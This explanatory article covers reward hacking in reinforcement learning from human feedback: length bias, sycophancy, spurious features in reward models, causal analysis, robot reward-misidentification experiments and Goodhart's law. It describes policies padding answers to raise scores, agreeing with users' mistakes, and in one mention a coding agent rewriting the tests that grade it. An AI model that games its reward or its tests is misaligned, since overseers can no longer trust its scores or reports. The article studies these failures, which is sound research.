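# Spurious correlations and causal structure in learned models: why reward hacking makes behaviour unreliable

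## What are spurious correlations, causal features and reward hacking?

Reward hacking is a failure of AI training in which a model raises its score without getting better at the task the score is meant to measure, and sometimes gets worse at it. Answer length is a well-studied example. When people compare two answers to the same question, they pick the longer one somewhat more often than chance. Developers use these choices to train a model that predicts which answers people will prefer, and it learns to give long answers high scores. When the developers then train a chatbot to score well with that model, the chatbot pads its answers.

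Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tracked the effect of length through each of these stages. In WebGPT, a set of general questions where people had judged pairs of answers, the longer answer won 55.7% of the time, compared with 59.6% for technical questions with user upvotes and 63.1% for dialogues where a machine supplied the preferences. These preferences for length are mild, yet training on the WebGPT data increased the average answer from 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 230. The score also rose, but when the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain remained. Few of those answers were close enough in length to compare, so they also examined a run that kept the model nearer to its starting point, where 15% of the gain remained. On the technical questions, about half remained.

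They then dropped the learned score and rewarded the model only for how close its answers came to a target length. On WebGPT, language models acting as judges preferred the resulting model to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained on the learned score. These judges may favour length. But the length-trained model's answers averaged only 118 tokens and did better than a baseline that took the longest of eight attempts, so some of the added length was probably useful detail.

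More recently, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also found a consistent but modest length bias in human preferences. Scoring models vary in how length affects their choices. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested several on right and wrong answers to school mathematics problems. DeBERTa, an older model, chose the right answer 83.7% of the time when it was the wordy one and 49.5% when it was the concise one. Four newer models had the opposite bias, against length, and one of them fell from 81.2% when the right answer was concise to 56.2% when it was wordy.

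Researchers call the chatbot being trained the policy, meaning a rule that produces answers, and the model that scores those answers the reward model. The true reward is how good an answer is by the standard the chatbot's designers intend. Nobody can compute the true reward, so training uses a proxy reward, which here is the reward model's score. Reward hacking means increasing the proxy reward in ways that do not increase the true reward, or that lower it. A causal feature of an answer is a property that affects the true reward when it alone is changed, such as correct arithmetic in a mathematics answer. A spurious feature is correlated with high true reward in the data, but changing it alone does not affect the true reward.

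### The training pipeline

The usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with a language model already trained on examples of good answers. For each prompt x, a person compares two answers and marks one, y_w, as better than the other, y_l. The data consist of many thousands of these preference pairs.

To turn choices into scores, developers assume that every answer has some hidden reward r and that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons:

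P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

When the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance. When they differ by one point, the higher-reward answer has about a 73% chance. The right-hand side depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so it can be written as σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

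The reward model is often a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss

L = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))]

where E is the average over all pairs. The loss is small when winners outscore losers by a wide margin. It contains nothing about why the winner won, so if length helps to separate winners from losers, scoring length lowers the loss. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that many different reward functions explain the same comparisons, and that a larger sample does not settle which of them is right.

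In the last stage the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy and π_ref the model it started from. The KL term, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities over answers have drifted from the starting model's, and β sets the price of drift. The penalty helps to keep the policy from forgetting what it already does well or sliding into repetitive text that happens to score highly. The policy that does best on this objective has a known form:

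π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

This formula shows how a small bias can grow. Suppose a reward model scored answers only by which was longer. To match the 55.7% in WebGPT, it would have to score the longer answer higher by ln(0.557/0.443), or about 0.23. Singhal and colleagues set β to 0.04. With that β, a lead of 0.23 multiplies the odds of the longer answer by exp(0.23/0.04), or roughly 300. The number is not a realistic estimate, because real reward models respond to much more than length and real training stops short of the optimum. Still, the penalty is the same for drift towards padding as for an equal drift towards better answers.

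*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same structure when an AI judge replaces the human one, or when the reward comes from an automatic check such as unit tests. The survey also covers hacks that need no misleading correlation, such as a coding agent rewriting the tests that grade it.

### Observing and intervening

Calling a feature spurious is a claim about causes. A causal graph shows such claims as a diagram, with a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effects. Suppose some writers are careful and others careless, and care makes their answers both longer and better. The graph then has an arrow from care to length and another from care to quality, but none from length to quality.

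Suppose half the writers are careful and half are careless. Careful writers give long answers 80% of the time and good answers 90% of the time, while careless writers give long answers 20% of the time and good answers 30% of the time. Overall, 78% of the long answers are good, compared with 42% of the short ones, so length predicts quality fairly well. If every writer had to pad their answers to the same great length, 60% of the answers would be good, which is the average of 90% and 30%. The share would also be 60% if every writer had to trim.

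The standard notation for this difference comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. P(good | long) is the chance that an answer is good given that one observes it to be long; P(good | do(long)) is the chance that it is good when someone makes it long. An intervention sets a variable from outside, and so cuts the arrows that would normally determine it. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, argues that no quantity of passive observation can answer a question about doing without assumptions about the causal graph. With the right graph one can sometimes calculate the answer. In the invented case,

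P(good | do(long)) = Σ P(good | long, care) · P(care)

where the sum runs over careful and careless writers, and the result is the 60% above. With real preference data, nobody recorded the care.

A reward model learns from data in which longer responses tend to be more careful. A policy trained against that reward model can intervene on length directly, making its responses longer without making them more careful.

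*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways that variables can be correlated without one directly causing the other: confounding, where they share a common cause, as length and quality do here, and selection, where the method of collecting the data creates the correlation. For example, if a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films get that many, then horror will be correlated with quality in that dataset.

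The same work supplies the formal condition that much of the later literature on reward models uses. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, apply it as follows. Let T be a prompt together with its answer, Z a spurious feature, and T(z) the version of T that would have existed had Z taken the value z, with all else fixed. A reward model r has counterfactual invariance to Z if

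r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all values z and z′.

If Z is length, an answer in 100 words and the same answer in 50 words must get the same score. Two such versions form a counterfactual pair. The condition applies to each answer individually, so it is stricter than requiring long and short answers to score the same on average.

It is hard to change a response's length while keeping all else fixed. Wang and colleagues concede that, given a response of length 100, it is very hard to create its counterfactual at length 50. Cutting a tight proof in half, for example, would remove a necessary step. Veitch and colleagues give the example of an enthusiastic reviewer who writes a longer, more detailed review, which readers find more helpful because of the detail. Length in that case is tied to content that affects quality, and a reward model that ignored both would be worse. A reward model should be invariant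 to length only when the extra length is padding. Veitch and colleagues leave each analyst to judge which dependencies are spurious for a particular use.

### The argument of Wang and colleagues

Wang and colleagues use these ideas to explain why reward hacking makes models unreliable. Their argument runs:

1. Preference data contain correlations that do not reflect causes.
2. A reward model trained on the data learns those correlations along with the real reasons for preference.
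3. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, including the spurious features.
4. The policy's behaviour then follows those features instead of the task, and people cannot rely on it.

They name four biases that arise this way. The first is length bias, described above. Sycophancy is agreeing with a user's mistaken claims, and a reward model can learn to favour it from annotators who prefer answers that flatter them. Concept bias is relying on a correlation between subject matter and a label. If most restaurant reviews that mention food are positive, for example, a model may label any review that mentions food as positive. Discrimination is letting details such as age, race or gender influence an answer, for instance about whether a patient should have priority for a kidney transplant.

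Wang and colleagues divide a reward model's error into a part that shrinks with more data or a larger model and a part that comes from flaws in the data. They put spurious correlations in the second part, so on their account more data of the same kind will not help. If annotators overrate length, a million more labels from them will contain the same bias. Pairs chosen to break the link between length and quality would provide new information.

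Their causal graph includes an arrow directly from the spurious feature to the human label, because labellers sometimes choose an answer for its length. Length is then a genuine cause of the label, and spurious only with respect to the true reward. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) restates the argument with a simpler graph, in which causal and non-causal factors both feed the predicted reward, and describes spurious features as having no causal relation to human labels. Showing labellers padded and unpadded versions of the same answer can test whether they like length itself or whether length merely accompanies what they like. If they do like length, the experiment will show that it is a cause of the label. Length would then be spurious only under the first description, which judges it against the true reward rather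 than the labels.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* partly acknowledges this in a footnote, which says that "true" in "true" causality "represents the user's belief about what is true", the user presumably being whoever applies the method. Someone must therefore name the spurious features first, because the theory does not identify them. The training penalty that Wang and colleagues propose then acts on those features.

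A hacked score leads to unreliable behaviour only if the correlation also fails. A spurious feature does little harm while it remains correlated with quality. That correlation can fail through distribution shift, a change between the cases a model was trained on and those it is later used on, or because the policy has begun to produce the feature without the quality.

### Shortcut learning and causal confusion

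These problems predate chatbots. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups failures of image and language models under the term shortcut learning. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. One image classifier recognised cows on grass but missed them on a beach. A pneumonia detector worked on X-rays from familiar hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scan, and to factor in how common pneumonia was there. Ordinary tests cannot catch such rules because their images come from the same source as the training images and contain the same shortcuts.

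Geirhos and colleagues also counted reward hacking as shortcut learning, citing a program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. This differs from the cow example because no data had linked pausing to good play.

The causal version of the idea came from imitation learning, where a model learns to act by copying an expert's recorded actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a model that learns to drive from images showing both the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model learns to brake when the light is on, which fits the recordings almost perfectly but fails on the road, where the light stays off until the car brakes. A second model, trained with the dashboard hidden, has to use the pedestrians in the image instead, and it drives well. One could expose the first model's mistake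 by intervening, switching the light on and off to see whether the expert's braking changes.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the model's input. In Pong, the extra information made the model better at predicting the expert's recorded moves but worse at playing the game. They also cite an earlier driving experiment in a video-game simulator, where a model given the car's past positions predicted the recordings better than one without them, but drove little more than half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

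Reward learning has the same weakness. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes work on three robot tasks in which models learned a reward from pairwise preferences and picked up the wrong causes even with many comparisons. The problem is still open in robotics. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that some researchers reject the causal explanation and instead blame a shift in the data caused by the model's own actions. It finds that, whichever explanation is right, each instance has so far needed its own fix or costly repeated queries to an expert, and that nobody has shown that a fix for one instance works for another.

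## Why do reward models learn features that do not make an answer better?

Three things can lead a reward model to give higher scores for a feature that does not improve answers. The labellers may like the feature for its own sake. The feature may be more common in the better answers they compare, so it helps to predict their choices even though nobody cares about it. Or the people who see the feature most often may also be the people who like it most, which makes it look more popular than it is. These causes can produce data that looks the same, but they need different remedies.

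### Labellers who like the feature

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, and asked practising lawyers to choose between paired answers. The answer intended to be better was longer in 99.3% of the pairs. The lawyers chose it 66.9% of the time, but length and quality were so closely tied that we cannot tell from their choices which one they were responding to.

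The researchers therefore brought 12 of the lawyers back to judge 300 of the pairs again. The excellent answers stayed the same, but the model rewrote each weaker answer to be longer than the excellent one by about as much as it had previously been shorter. The excellent answers had won 70.3% of these pairs the first time, and now they won 43.7%. If the rewriting reversed the effect of length and changed nothing else, length would have added about 13.3 percentage points to the excellent answers' win rate the first time and subtracted the same amount the second time. Everything else would then account for the remaining 7.0 points of the original 20.3-point lead over chance. This split is uncertain, partly because so few lawyers took part. The new versions may also have been better, since a longer legal analysis has room for more points.

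In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers, strengthening one feature and changing as little else as possible, then compared which versions people and reward models preferred. In the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers contained a list, labellers had chosen it 65.5% of the time. People also preferred lists in the controlled pairs, and the reward models' choices differed from theirs in only about 15% of cases, so the preference for lists seems to be real.

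The results for jargon were different. In the training data, labellers chose the answer with more jargon 54.4% of the time, but jargon was less popular in the controlled pairs, where the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. Jargon in the training data had probably accompanied something else that people liked. Across the five features in the study, the average correlation between a feature and people's choices was −0.12, compared with +0.36 for a reward model's choices. These comparisons are rough because each feature had only 100 pairs with human judgements and the participants had not labelled the training data.

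Without controlled pairs, it is hard to tell whether raters prefer length itself or what longer answers contain. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that length was more strongly associated with people's ratings than any other feature it measured, after accounting for the prompt, the model and the answer's position. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a similar pattern in AI judges of medical answers. On one dataset, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. The longer answers in both studies may have been more useful, but *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this, at least in medicine. The preferred answers to its clinical cases were longer, but preference was associated with lower scores on the criteria that mattered most for safety.

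### Features that accompany quality

A reward model can favour length even if labellers care only about quality. A small least-squares example shows why. For simplicity, the model in this example learns from quality scores instead of comparisons.

Let q be the quality of an answer and l its length, both scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. The model can measure length exactly, but it has only a noisy reading of quality, m = q + e, where the error e has variance 0.36 and is unrelated to q and l. The model predicts quality with the score

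s = a·m + b·l

and training picks the weights a and b that make the average squared error as small as possible. Those weights satisfy two equations:

1.36a + 0.8b = 1

0.8a + b = 0.8

The numbers on the left are the variance of m (1 + 0.36), the covariance of m and l (0.8) and the variance of l (1). The numbers on the right are the covariances of q with m and with l. The second equation gives b = 0.8 − 0.8a. Substituting this into the first equation gives 0.72a = 0.36, so a = 0.5 and b = 0.4.

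Length alone predicts quality as 0.8l, with an error variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, the same as that of the noisy reading. The model therefore has two equally accurate estimates of quality with unrelated errors, and the best prediction is their average, 0.5m + 0.4l.

The score explains 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 82% of the variance in quality, so its correlation with quality is √0.82, or about 0.91. A model that ignored length would reach only 0.86, so a model should use length to predict quality on data like these.

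Suppose someone pads an answer until it is two standard deviations longer and changes nothing else. The reading m stays the same and quality does not rise, but the score rises by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. A policy trained against the score can gain that 0.8 by padding.

Length is useful to the model only because it is easier to measure than quality, so its weight depends on how accurately the model reads quality. If the error variance of that reading falls from 0.36 to 0.09, the weights become 0.8 on the reading and 0.16 on length. With a perfect reading, length gets no weight.

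### Who asks and who judges

Chatbot companies often collect preferences by showing users two answers to a question they typed and letting them pick one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that a user's background can then affect both the texts they see and the choices they make. In their example, some users are medical experts. The experts ask about niche topics, so they get answers full of medical jargon, and their work also makes them more likely to prefer such answers.

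As an invented example, suppose that experts choose the more technical answer 80% of the time and other users choose it 30% of the time. If experts make 80% of the comparisons that include a technical answer, that answer will win 70% of them (0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30%). But if only 20% of users are experts, it would win just 40% of the same comparisons when judged by a random sample of users. A reward model trained on the first set of choices would learn to favour the technical answer for everyone, although most users usually prefer the less technical one.

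Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use this example to ask when recorded preferences can reveal causes at all. They treat the prompt and its two answers as a treatment, like the drug in a clinical trial, and the person's choice as the outcome. Write L(x; y, y′) for the choice that a person would make if shown prompt x with answers y and y′, with 1 meaning the first answer and 0 the second. Each person sees only a few prompts and answers, so most of these choices never happen. Three conditions make it possible to work out the average choice anyway:

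- Consistency: the recorded label L is the choice the person would make when shown those texts, so L = L(X; Y, Y′).
- Unconfoundedness: L(x; y, y′) is independent of (X, Y, Y′), which means that the texts people happen to see are unrelated to how they would judge any given texts.
- Positivity: every combination of a prompt and two answers has some chance of appearing, so 0 < P(X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′) < 1.

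If all three hold, then

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′]

The share of all people who would choose the first answer equals the share who chose it among those who saw the pair.

Labellers may be inconsistent when their choices depend on something other than the texts, such as which answer is on the left. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that labellers' working conditions may also shift their choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days. They picked the same side 73.9% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better.

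Raters' random changes of mind average out over many labels, but some of their inconsistency is not random. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that excluding the most inconsistent raters raised the average harm rating and reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

The medical example violates unconfoundedness. If the data identify which users are experts, developers can estimate each group's preferences separately. Positivity must then hold within each group, so some experts must judge the plain answers that ordinary users usually see, and some ordinary users must judge the technical ones.

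Taken literally, positivity is impossible for language, because no dataset can include every possible answer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with a weaker condition, latent positivity. They assume that the reward depends on a text only through a limited set of features: some belong to the prompt, such as its topic (Z^X), and others to the answer, such as its correctness or length (Z^T for one answer and Z′^T for the other). It is then enough that every combination of feature values can occur:

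0 < P(Z^T = z, Z′^T = z′, Z^X = z^X) < 1

A reward model can then judge a new answer from earlier answers with the same features. But some combinations are rare, such as a short but complete answer or an informal reply to a question about work. The first round of the legal study nearly broke the condition, since the better answer was the shorter one in fewer than 1% of pairs. Choosing the features is also difficult, because the set must include everything that affects the reward and leave out whatever merely accompanies it, and nobody has a complete list.

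To see what happens when combinations are missing from the training data, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a public dataset in which labellers had judged answers to one set of prompts for helpfulness and answers to another set for harmlessness. Other researchers had added artificial labels so that every pair of answers was also judged by the other standard. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied how often a training prompt came with its original standard, from half the time to always, and gave the reward model the applicable standard as an input.

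As the share rose, a plain reward model's accuracy on new cases rose from 60.9% to 64.1% for the usual pairing and fell from 60.0% to 54.9% for the unusual one. A test with only usual cases would have shown an improvement. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also tried two designs meant to keep the type of prompt separate from the standard. The better one scored 58.9% on unusual cases when they made up a tenth of the training data, compared with 55.9% for the plain model. When the training data had no unusual cases, all three models scored below 55% on such cases.

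### Does more data help?

Wang and colleagues argue that collecting more data does not remove spurious correlations. In the least-squares example, this is true of more data of the same kind. The weights 0.5 and 0.4 depend on the variances and correlations, not on the number of examples. With 100 examples, the estimated weight on length will usually fall within about 0.12 of 0.4, and with 10,000 within about 0.012. The extra examples make the estimate more precise, but the weight is still no use for judging padded answers.

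Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, describe the same problem in direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They assume that people's choices depend only on core features. A spurious feature can still gain weight if preferred answers have more of it on average, or if differences in it correlate with differences in the core features. Both conditions depend only on the distribution the pairs come from, so training on more pairs from that distribution does not help.

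More data of the same kind can still help when the causal features are readable and the spurious pattern is strong but not perfect. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied such a case using scores for how truthful an answer is and how well it follows instructions. They defined the reward as a quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score, used it to label 15,000 pairs for each training set, and hid the scores from the reward model. They then tested the model on new pairs in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. It was right on 64.5% of these pairs when differences in the two scores were uncorrelated in training, and on 57.8% when the correlation was 0.9. On new pairs like those in training, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%.

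Only pairs in which the two features point in opposite directions reveal how much each one matters. If the differences follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of such pairs is

1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π

which is 50% when ρ is 0 and about 14% when ρ is 0.9. A larger dataset would contain more of them, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that with unlimited data the right weights are in principle recoverable. The length example is different because its reading of quality stays noisy however many examples there are. Real reward models may fall between the two, since they learn to read quality from the same data. If a bigger dataset improves that reading, the weight on length should fall. Wang and colleagues' division of errors into those that shrink with data and those that do not is therefore too sharp for features that merely accompany quality.

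Adding examples in which length is unrelated to quality reduces the weight on length much faster. Suppose developers add as many of these examples as there were in the original data. The correlation between length and quality in the combined data is 0.4, and the best weights become 0.7 on the noisy reading and 0.12 on length. If the developers used only the new examples, the weight on length would be zero.

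The new weights make the model slightly worse on the original kind of data, where its correlation with quality drops from 0.91 to 0.88. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with a similar trade-off, in which balancing length in the training data weakened the link between reward and length but also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failures on prompts where people prefer a longer answer. Length may be a causal feature on those prompts, or at least one that labellers like.

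Randomizing answer length does not help if labellers like length itself, because they would still choose longer answers and the reward model would correctly learn that preference. The developers would need labels from a source without that preference, or would have to accept it as part of what they want. In the medical example, the data would still be misleading even if length and jargon varied at random. Assigning prompts to judges at random would help, because experts and ordinary users would then see the same mix of prompts.

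### Choosing which comparisons to collect

Labels are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to choose the most useful comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey, treat this as a problem of experimental design. For a reward model that adds up weighted features, the information in one comparison is

p(1 − p) · d dᵀ

where p is the predicted chance that the first answer wins and d is the list of differences between the two answers' features. A comparison is informative when the answers differ a lot and the result is hard to predict. One common method picks the set of comparisons with the most information in total, which favours differences that are rare in the data so far. If long answers are usually better, it would look for pairs in which the longer answer is worse, provided that the model represents length and quality as separate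 features.

Other methods collect labels for the comparisons where the model is least certain. These may miss the problem because the model in the least-squares example has very little uncertainty about its weight on length after 10,000 examples. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which uses active selection to reduce the number of labels needed, warns that its method may amplify biases in the prompts, annotators or judges.

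Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, tested active selection on six small grid-world tasks with built-in spurious features. In one task, an agent must carry a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops, so in runs where the agent walks straight to the goal, still water coincides with reaching the goal. A reward model can then learn to reward still water, which the agent can produce by stopping anywhere.

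Chen and colleagues' method picks the run whose rank would be most informative to the model, then uses comparisons to place it in an ordered list of earlier runs. Each placement implies many more preferences, because a run is preferred to every run below it. With the same number of comparisons, agents trained on the resulting rewards earned an average true return of 17.65 on a task with lava to avoid, compared with 8.70 for ordinary preference learning. On a task with an empty room, the figures were 18.13 and 12.90. The gains on two other tasks were small, and on one of these every method did badly. Each result comes from only five experimental runs, and Chen and colleagues say the statistical evidence is not particularly strong. Choosing individual pairs by expected information, without the ordered list, was often no better than ordinary preference learning.

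This kind of selection can only use runs or answers that already exist. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar propose generating new pairs that differ in a single feature, and asking people to explain their choices. They did not test either idea, but the longer versions of weak answers in the legal study show that developers can produce combinations that almost never appear in ordinary data collection. Moya and colleagues make pairs of equal quality that differ only in a spurious feature, then label each answer the winner equally often. Using the pairs whose two scores differed most reduced the model's reliance on the feature about as much as using a larger random selection. To make such pairs, someone has to know which feature is spurious and be able to change it without changing the answer's quality.

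Human error may also limit the gains from active selection. Chen and colleagues kept the noise in their preferences low and warn that their method may be sensitive to noise. One wrong comparison can misplace a run in the list, and every preference derived from its position may be wrong too.

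## Why does an accurate reward model fail when a policy is trained against it?

Developers usually test a reward model on labelled comparisons held back from its training, which measures how well it ranks answers like those it learned from. Training a policy changes the answers that the model has to score, and an error that hardly mattered on the test can then determine what the policy does. This is clearest in simulated robots, because researchers can calculate the true reward and measure how much of it a policy loses.

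### Accurate rewards and failing robots

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models for three tasks: moving a jointed arm to a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. Each task has a formula for the true reward. The researchers trained an expert policy on that formula and recorded 324 runs in which the share of random actions ranged from none to all. Pairing every run with every other gave 52,326 comparisons. They used the formula to decide which run in each pair was better, so the labels contained no mistakes. The reward models' inputs included everything needed to work out the true reward.

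The researchers tested each reward model on 1,770 pairs from 60 new runs. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, and averaged the results over three repetitions.

| Task | Test pairs ranked correctly | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
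| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

A policy can also do badly because reinforcement learning failed to find good behaviour. To check for this, Tien and colleagues used the learned reward to score both the policy trained on it and the policy trained on the true reward. In the feeding task, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277, while the policy trained on the true reward scored 124 despite being much more successful at the task. The order was the same in the other two tasks. Reinforcement learning had therefore found behaviour that the reward model scored highly, and the fault lay in the reward model. In a fourth task, where a simulated animal has to run, the reward model trained on all the comparisons gave the higher score to the policy trained on the true reward. The other policy therefore ran poorly mainly because reinforcement learning had failed to optimise the learned reward.

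In most of the feeding robot's recorded runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. When the spoon is in front of the face, its distance from the mouth equals the signed difference between their positions, so the recordings did little to distinguish the two, and the reward model learned the signed difference. When the spoon is 20 centimetres behind the mouth, the distance is 20 but the signed difference is −20, which the model scored as better than a spoon at the lips. The policy learned to move the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

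This failure can occur without a spurious feature. The spoon's position relative to the mouth is a causal feature, but the model had learned the wrong relationship between that position and the reward, so removing irrelevant inputs did not help with feeding.

In the reaching task, the reward model's inputs included joint angles and speeds, which have no effect on the true reward, but in the recordings faster rotation went with slightly higher reward. The policy folded the arm and spun it much faster than in any recording. The reward model had correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach, but it gave a folded, spinning arm a very high score. Removing all the irrelevant inputs improved performance drastically, and the more of them were left in, the worse the policy performed.

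Test accuracy poorly predicted which reward model would produce the better policy. When a simulated labeller made mistakes on fewer than 3% of pairs, test accuracy stayed as high as with perfect labels, but the policies became far worse. One reward model with 99.5% accuracy on held-out data produced a worse policy than another with 98.5%. Tien and colleagues also measured how far learned rewards were from the true reward in the feeding task. The reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect labels on the recorded runs (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it in the situations that the trained policies reached (0.164 against 0.130).

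As the number of comparisons grew from 780 to 7,140 and then 52,326, success at feeding rose from 6% to 44% and then 60%, but success at scratching never rose above about 1%. Scratching improved drastically when the model was given an input that showed whether a scratch had taken place, although it could in principle have worked this out from its other inputs. These were small neural networks with hand-chosen inputs, so the success rates are weak evidence about chatbots. But they show that a reward model can rank recorded behaviour almost perfectly and a policy trained against it can still fail almost every time.

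### How training magnifies an error

With k = 1/β for the strength of optimisation and s for the score, the formula given earlier for the best policy under a KL penalty becomes

π_k(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(k · s(y))

When k is 0, this is the base policy. As k grows, probability moves towards the answers with the highest scores. Differentiating the average true reward R with respect to k gives

d E_k[R] / dk = Cov_k(s, R)

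where the subscript means that the average and the covariance are over the answers that the policy produces at strength k. A little more optimisation therefore helps if, among the policy's current answers, those with higher scores also tend to have higher true reward. A held-out test checks this relation among the recorded answers, and it can disappear as the policy changes.

The least-squares example from earlier shows how. That reward model gives weight 0.5 to a noisy reading of quality and 0.4 to length, because longer answers in its training data were usually better. Suppose that length and quality are independent in the base policy's answers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the error in the reading of quality still has variance 0.36. Suppose also that readers dislike answers of extreme length, so that the true reward is R = q − ½l². (Including this penalty in the training data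 would not have changed the two weights, because l² is uncorrelated with both inputs when the data are normal.)

If all the variables are normal, multiplying by the exponential moves their means and leaves their variances alone. Average quality rises by 0.5k and average length by 0.4k. The average error in the reading rises too, by 0.36 × 0.5k = 0.18k, because the policy also shifts towards answers whose quality the reward model overestimates. The gains are

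proxy gain = 0.5(0.5k + 0.18k) + 0.4(0.4k) = 0.5k

true gain = 0.5k − ½(0.4k)² = 0.5k − 0.08k²

| k | KL divergence from the base policy | Rise in average length (standard deviations) | Proxy gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 3.125 | 2.44 | 1.25 | 1.56 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 6.25 | 2.0 | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| 6.25 | 9.77 | 2.5 | 3.13 | 0 |
| 8 | 16 | 3.2 | 4.00 | −1.12 |

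The true gain peaks at k = 3.125, and after k = 6.25 the policy is worse than the initial policy. The proxy gain rises at a steady rate throughout, so a developer watching only the score would see nothing unusual at either point.

Without the penalty for extreme length, the true gain would be 0.5k however large k became, so the answers would keep getting better even as they became absurdly long. A spurious feature therefore wastes some of the optimisation, but it lowers the true reward only if too much of it does harm or if it displaces something valuable.

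Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, generalises this argument. He writes the reward as αq + (1 − α)s, where q is now the chance that an answer is acceptable, s is a spurious feature and α measures how well the reward is aligned with acceptability. Training multiplies the probability of answers of quality q by exp(αkq) and by a second factor, the average of exp((1 − α)ks) among the base policy's answers of that quality. If the spurious feature is unrelated to quality, the second factor is the same at every q, and training still improves quality. If the feature is more common among bad answers, the second factor is larger for them and can outweigh the first when k is large. Gans notes that this can happen even when the reward looked predictive in the preference data, if the feature has a different relationship to quality in the answers the policy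 gives after deployment.

### The kinds of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. In AI research, Goodhart's law usually means that a proxy becomes less useful as optimisation against it gets stronger. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes four ways this can happen, from a classification that Garrabrant had developed with David Manheim.

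Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Height is correlated with basketball ability, but a team picked for height alone will be less able than expected from the general trend. The 0.18k rise in reading error in the worked example is regressional. It makes the score too high, but it cannot make true reward fall if the noise is normally distributed. One remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average in proportion to its noise, but this requires a good model of the noise.

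Causal Goodhart occurs when someone tries to achieve a goal by raising a proxy that correlates with it but does not cause it. Demski and Garrabrant's example is carrying an umbrella to make it rain. Padding an answer to make it better is the same mistake. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) also use length as their example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They expect causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart in experiments, with the true reward lagging behind the proxy instead of falling.

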